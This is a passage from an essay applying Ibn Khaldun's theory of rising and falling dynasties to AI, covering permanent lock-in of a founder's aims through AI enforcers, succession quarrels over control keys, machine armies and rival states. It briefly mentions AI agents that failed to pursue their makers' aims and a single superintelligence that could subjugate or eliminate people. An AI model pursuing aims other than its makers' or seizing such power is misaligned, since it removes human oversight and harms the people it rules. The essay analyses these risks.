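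The conclusion depends on large assumptions. Somebody has to build AGI that reliably pursues the aims its makers choose, which OpenAI's agents failed to do in July 2026. The institution also needs enough power to survive attack, so the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up. The paper claims only that this kind of lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

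In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in as a weakness in his own argument about AI and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. The later paper is much more thorough, but it still concerns machines that nobody has built, and no company has yet kept a general-purpose AI model in service for ten years.

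### Tariq Ali's reply from Ibn Khaldun

*Navigating Human Disempowerment* (Ali, 2024), one of the few texts that apply Ibn Khaldun to AI, argues nearly the opposite, that nobody can bind later generations. Tariq Ali wrote the essay for a course on AI governance and discloses that the AI model GPT-4o wrote or edited some passages.

Ali starts from Ibn Khaldun's remark that a pedigree is useless once people know of it only from remote history. He takes this to mean that a group consists of people now in contact with one another. The dead and the unborn are not part of it, so a founder's plan lasts only while the people in charge still want it.

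Ali imagines a scientist, Evelyn Hartley, who sets up a government agency to keep automation under human control. Five years later she hands much of the agency's work to machines because her human staff cannot keep up with the companies they regulate. Ali then supposes that she had written a permanent rule requiring "proper human oversight". Her later self could keep the wording but interpret "proper" very loosely, since her earlier self would not be there to object.

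Ali and the lock-in paper therefore disagree about whether an absent founder can ever correct his successors. Ali allows that a founder's ideals could survive in one case, if he lived forever and never changed. He thinks this implausible, because someone who could not adapt his beliefs to new conditions would be brittle and would probably destroy himself.

That objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI system instructed to keep one family in power could adopt any new weapon or tax without changing its aim.

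Ali's argument is stronger when applied to the people who look after the stored copy of the founder, since they must decide when to consult it, how to phrase the question and which facts to supply. Ibn Khaldun describes a similar problem in section 42. Early rulers are easy to meet, but later ones put a doorkeeper between themselves and the public, and then restrict access further. Eventually, ministers who want to control a young prince keep even his father's friends away, telling him that meeting them would lower his dignity. The copy would be easier to isolate than any prince, because it would have only the information its keepers gave it.

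The founder might also put AI systems in charge of the questions. His plan would then depend entirely on those systems keeping the aims he gave them.

### Quarrels among heirs

A founder would also have to choose whether the machines obey his heirs or his own stored instructions. Neither Ali nor the lock-in paper discusses this choice. If the machines obey each heir in turn, the family keeps power, but every heir can reinterpret the founder's wishes, as Ali expects. If they obey the stored instructions, the founder's aims survive, but his grandson becomes sultan in name only and would have a strong motive to find an engineer who could change the instructions.

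AI enforcers would end some of the quarrels Ibn Khaldun describes. In section 46, the great men of a dynasty compete for leadership and kill one another, until the ruler destroys those who are left. A general without troops could not take part in such a fight. And if the ruler's cameras and drones filled every province, a frightened prince could not found his own state as Abd al-Rahman did in Spain.

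The heirs could still fight over who commanded the machines. Ibn Khaldun says in section 10 that "politics requires that only one person exercise control", because people who share control may disagree and destroy everything. Suppose a founder ignores this advice and leaves one digital key to each of five heirs, with any three keys enough to command the machines. The heirs have 100 units of revenue to divide:

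- Heirs A, B and C join forces and take about 33 each, leaving nothing for D and E.
- D and E offer C 40 if he changes sides, and keep 30 each. All three are better off than before.
- A and B now have nothing, so they make a better offer to D or E.

Under any division, some group of three heirs could do better by making a new one, so the quarrel could go on indefinitely even if every machine obeyed perfectly.

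The Gulf ruling families mostly settle their internal quarrels because an outsider could take everything from the whole family. If machines removed that threat, relatives would lose one of their best reasons to compromise.

A single key would avoid the bargaining but make the prize larger, because whoever held it would have all the power. A defeated prince used to have some followers, and perhaps a province, with which he could bargain or try again, but the keyholder's relatives would have nothing. Succession disputes might become shorter and involve fewer people, but a theft or a murder could decide who ruled the country.

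### Why poor outsiders won

In Ibn Khaldun's account, poor outsiders can beat rich dynasties because battles depend mainly on what soldiers believe. In section 35 he lists numbers, weapons and tactics among the visible causes of victory, but he thinks hidden causes, such as rumours, ambushes and sudden fear, usually decide battles. He rejects the earlier writer al-Turtushi's view that the side with a larger number of famous champions wins, even if it has only one more. He thinks that when two armies are about the same size, the one with a single group solidarity beats the one made up of many groups.

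He gives the example of desert peoples, who attack, withdraw and attack again, and so need something solid behind them to fall back on. Bedouin armies used the camels that carried their families. Once they grew rich, they left their families at home and lined up baggage animals and tents instead, and the soldiers ran away because they weren't willing to die for tents.

In Ibn Khaldun's account, believers can beat much larger armies only because the enemy runs away. If an army of 10,000 men flees after losing 1,500, a challenger has to defeat only those 1,500. If the army were 10,000 machines that fought until destroyed, he would have to defeat all of them, nearly seven times as many. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much of solidarity's advantage comes from the other side's fear.

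The nearest thing to a non-human army in section 35 is the Persian elephants at al-Qadisiyya, which carried wooden towers full of soldiers. They pressed the Muslims hard on the third day of the battle, until some Arab fighters got in among them and struck their trunks with swords. The elephants fled back to their stables in Ctesiphon, and the Persian army broke the next day. Machines would not panic, but they would still have weak points that a few determined people could look for.

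Something like this happened on 7 October 2023 at the fence around Gaza, where Israel relied heavily on sensors and remotely operated guns. Hamas fighters used small drones to knock out cameras and guns on the towers, then broke through in many places. But Israel's far stronger army regained control of the area within days. Solidarity can help a small group keep a secret and accept terrible risks, and that may be enough to get past an automated defence. Taking over a state would be much harder, because the defenders could send more machines and nobody on their side would defect.

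A challenger also needs time and somewhere to wait until the dynasty is weak enough to attack. Desertion is one of the clearest signs of that weakness, so if the ruler's machines never deserted, the challenger might never know when to attack.

A challenger might not find a refuge either. Ibn Khaldun reports in section 51 that many people expected the Mahdi, a saviour who would restore justice at the end of time, to appear in some remote province that no dynasty controlled. He ridicules them for thinking a saviour could succeed without group solidarity behind him, but the challengers in his own account often start in such places too. Drones and satellites could leave very few places beyond a dynasty's control.

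### Rivals with equal machines

Another state with AI as good as the ruler's would be a more dangerous challenger than a desert tribe. It could match his machines without needing to frighten anyone, and it could arm and shelter his exiles.

Some states with AI enforcers would not be rivals in this sense. North African rulers in Ibn Khaldun's time hired European Christians because they held formation when other troops fled. But according to section 35, the rulers used them only against Arabs and Berbers, fearing that they would side with the enemy in a holy war. Similarly, a government that bought its machines abroad might trust them against its own people but could hardly rely on them in a conflict with the country that made them.

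Rival states would obstruct the permanent institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, because it needs those who hold most of the world's power to support it or at least not oppose it. Ali also thinks several powerful AI systems would be safer than one. A single system that needed nobody could treat people as pets or wipe them out, whereas several would have to co-operate and could check one another. He does not recommend having several, because he expects endless conflict between them, but he prefers it to depending on one superintelligence.

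Rivals might still threaten a ruler guarded by machines, but it is less clear that they would make him treat ordinary people better. King Bahram had a reason to treat farmers well, because his injustice had weakened Persia and rival kings had begun to covet it. If a country's strength came from its data centres and robot factories, rivalry would give its ruler a reason to build more of those instead. Drago and Laine suggest that a state which taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that did not.

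The rivals could also stop competing. Ibn Khaldun says that evenly matched groups each keep their own territory, and rulers with equal machines might agree to leave one another alone. No challenger would then come from outside, and he says a senile dynasty can linger under those conditions. He still expected it to waste away like a body without food, but income from automated production could sustain it.

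### What the cycle cost

An end to the cycle would also end much suffering. The famines of a dynasty's last years kill the poor, who cannot pay the higher price of grain. According to section 49, plague follows the hunger and the fighting. Ibn Khaldun wrongly blamed it on air corrupted by overcrowding, though hunger and crowding do help many diseases spread.

Conquest could be even worse. The Mongol leader Hulagu ended the Abbasid caliphate when he took Baghdad in 1258, and he later told the king of France that his army had killed more than 200,000 people there. He may have been boasting, but no one disputes the massacre. In Syria, the Assad dynasty fell in less than two weeks, but only after nearly fourteen years of war that had killed more than half a million people.

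Even so, Hargadon (2026), in *AI and the Cycles of History*, thinks something valuable would be lost. His essay does not mention Ibn Khaldun, but it describes a similar pattern in which societies drift away from reality until a crisis forces them to start again. He writes that the crisis was brutal but also brought renewal, because it removed the people who had profited from the drift. He argues that AI could stop this cycle, partly because a ruler would need fewer people, so fewer would have the chance to defect.

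Ibn Khaldun offers some support for the idea of renewal, since he thought new dynasties ruled more justly than old ones. Hargadon also warns that postponing small crises may lead to a much larger one, but he does not show that this usually happens. Hargadon's main modern example is Japan's thirty years of slow growth, during which most Japanese stayed prosperous and politically free.

The cycle is also a very destructive way to get rid of bad rulers. Elections can do it without a famine or an invading army. Even in Ibn Khaldun's account, governors who broke away with a province usually didn't need a war. People who could vote their rulers out would lose nothing if the cycle ended. The subjects of a ruler who wastes the treasury on his pleasures, as in Ibn Khaldun's fifth stage, would be spared the war that used to remove him, but they might have to live under him for much longer.
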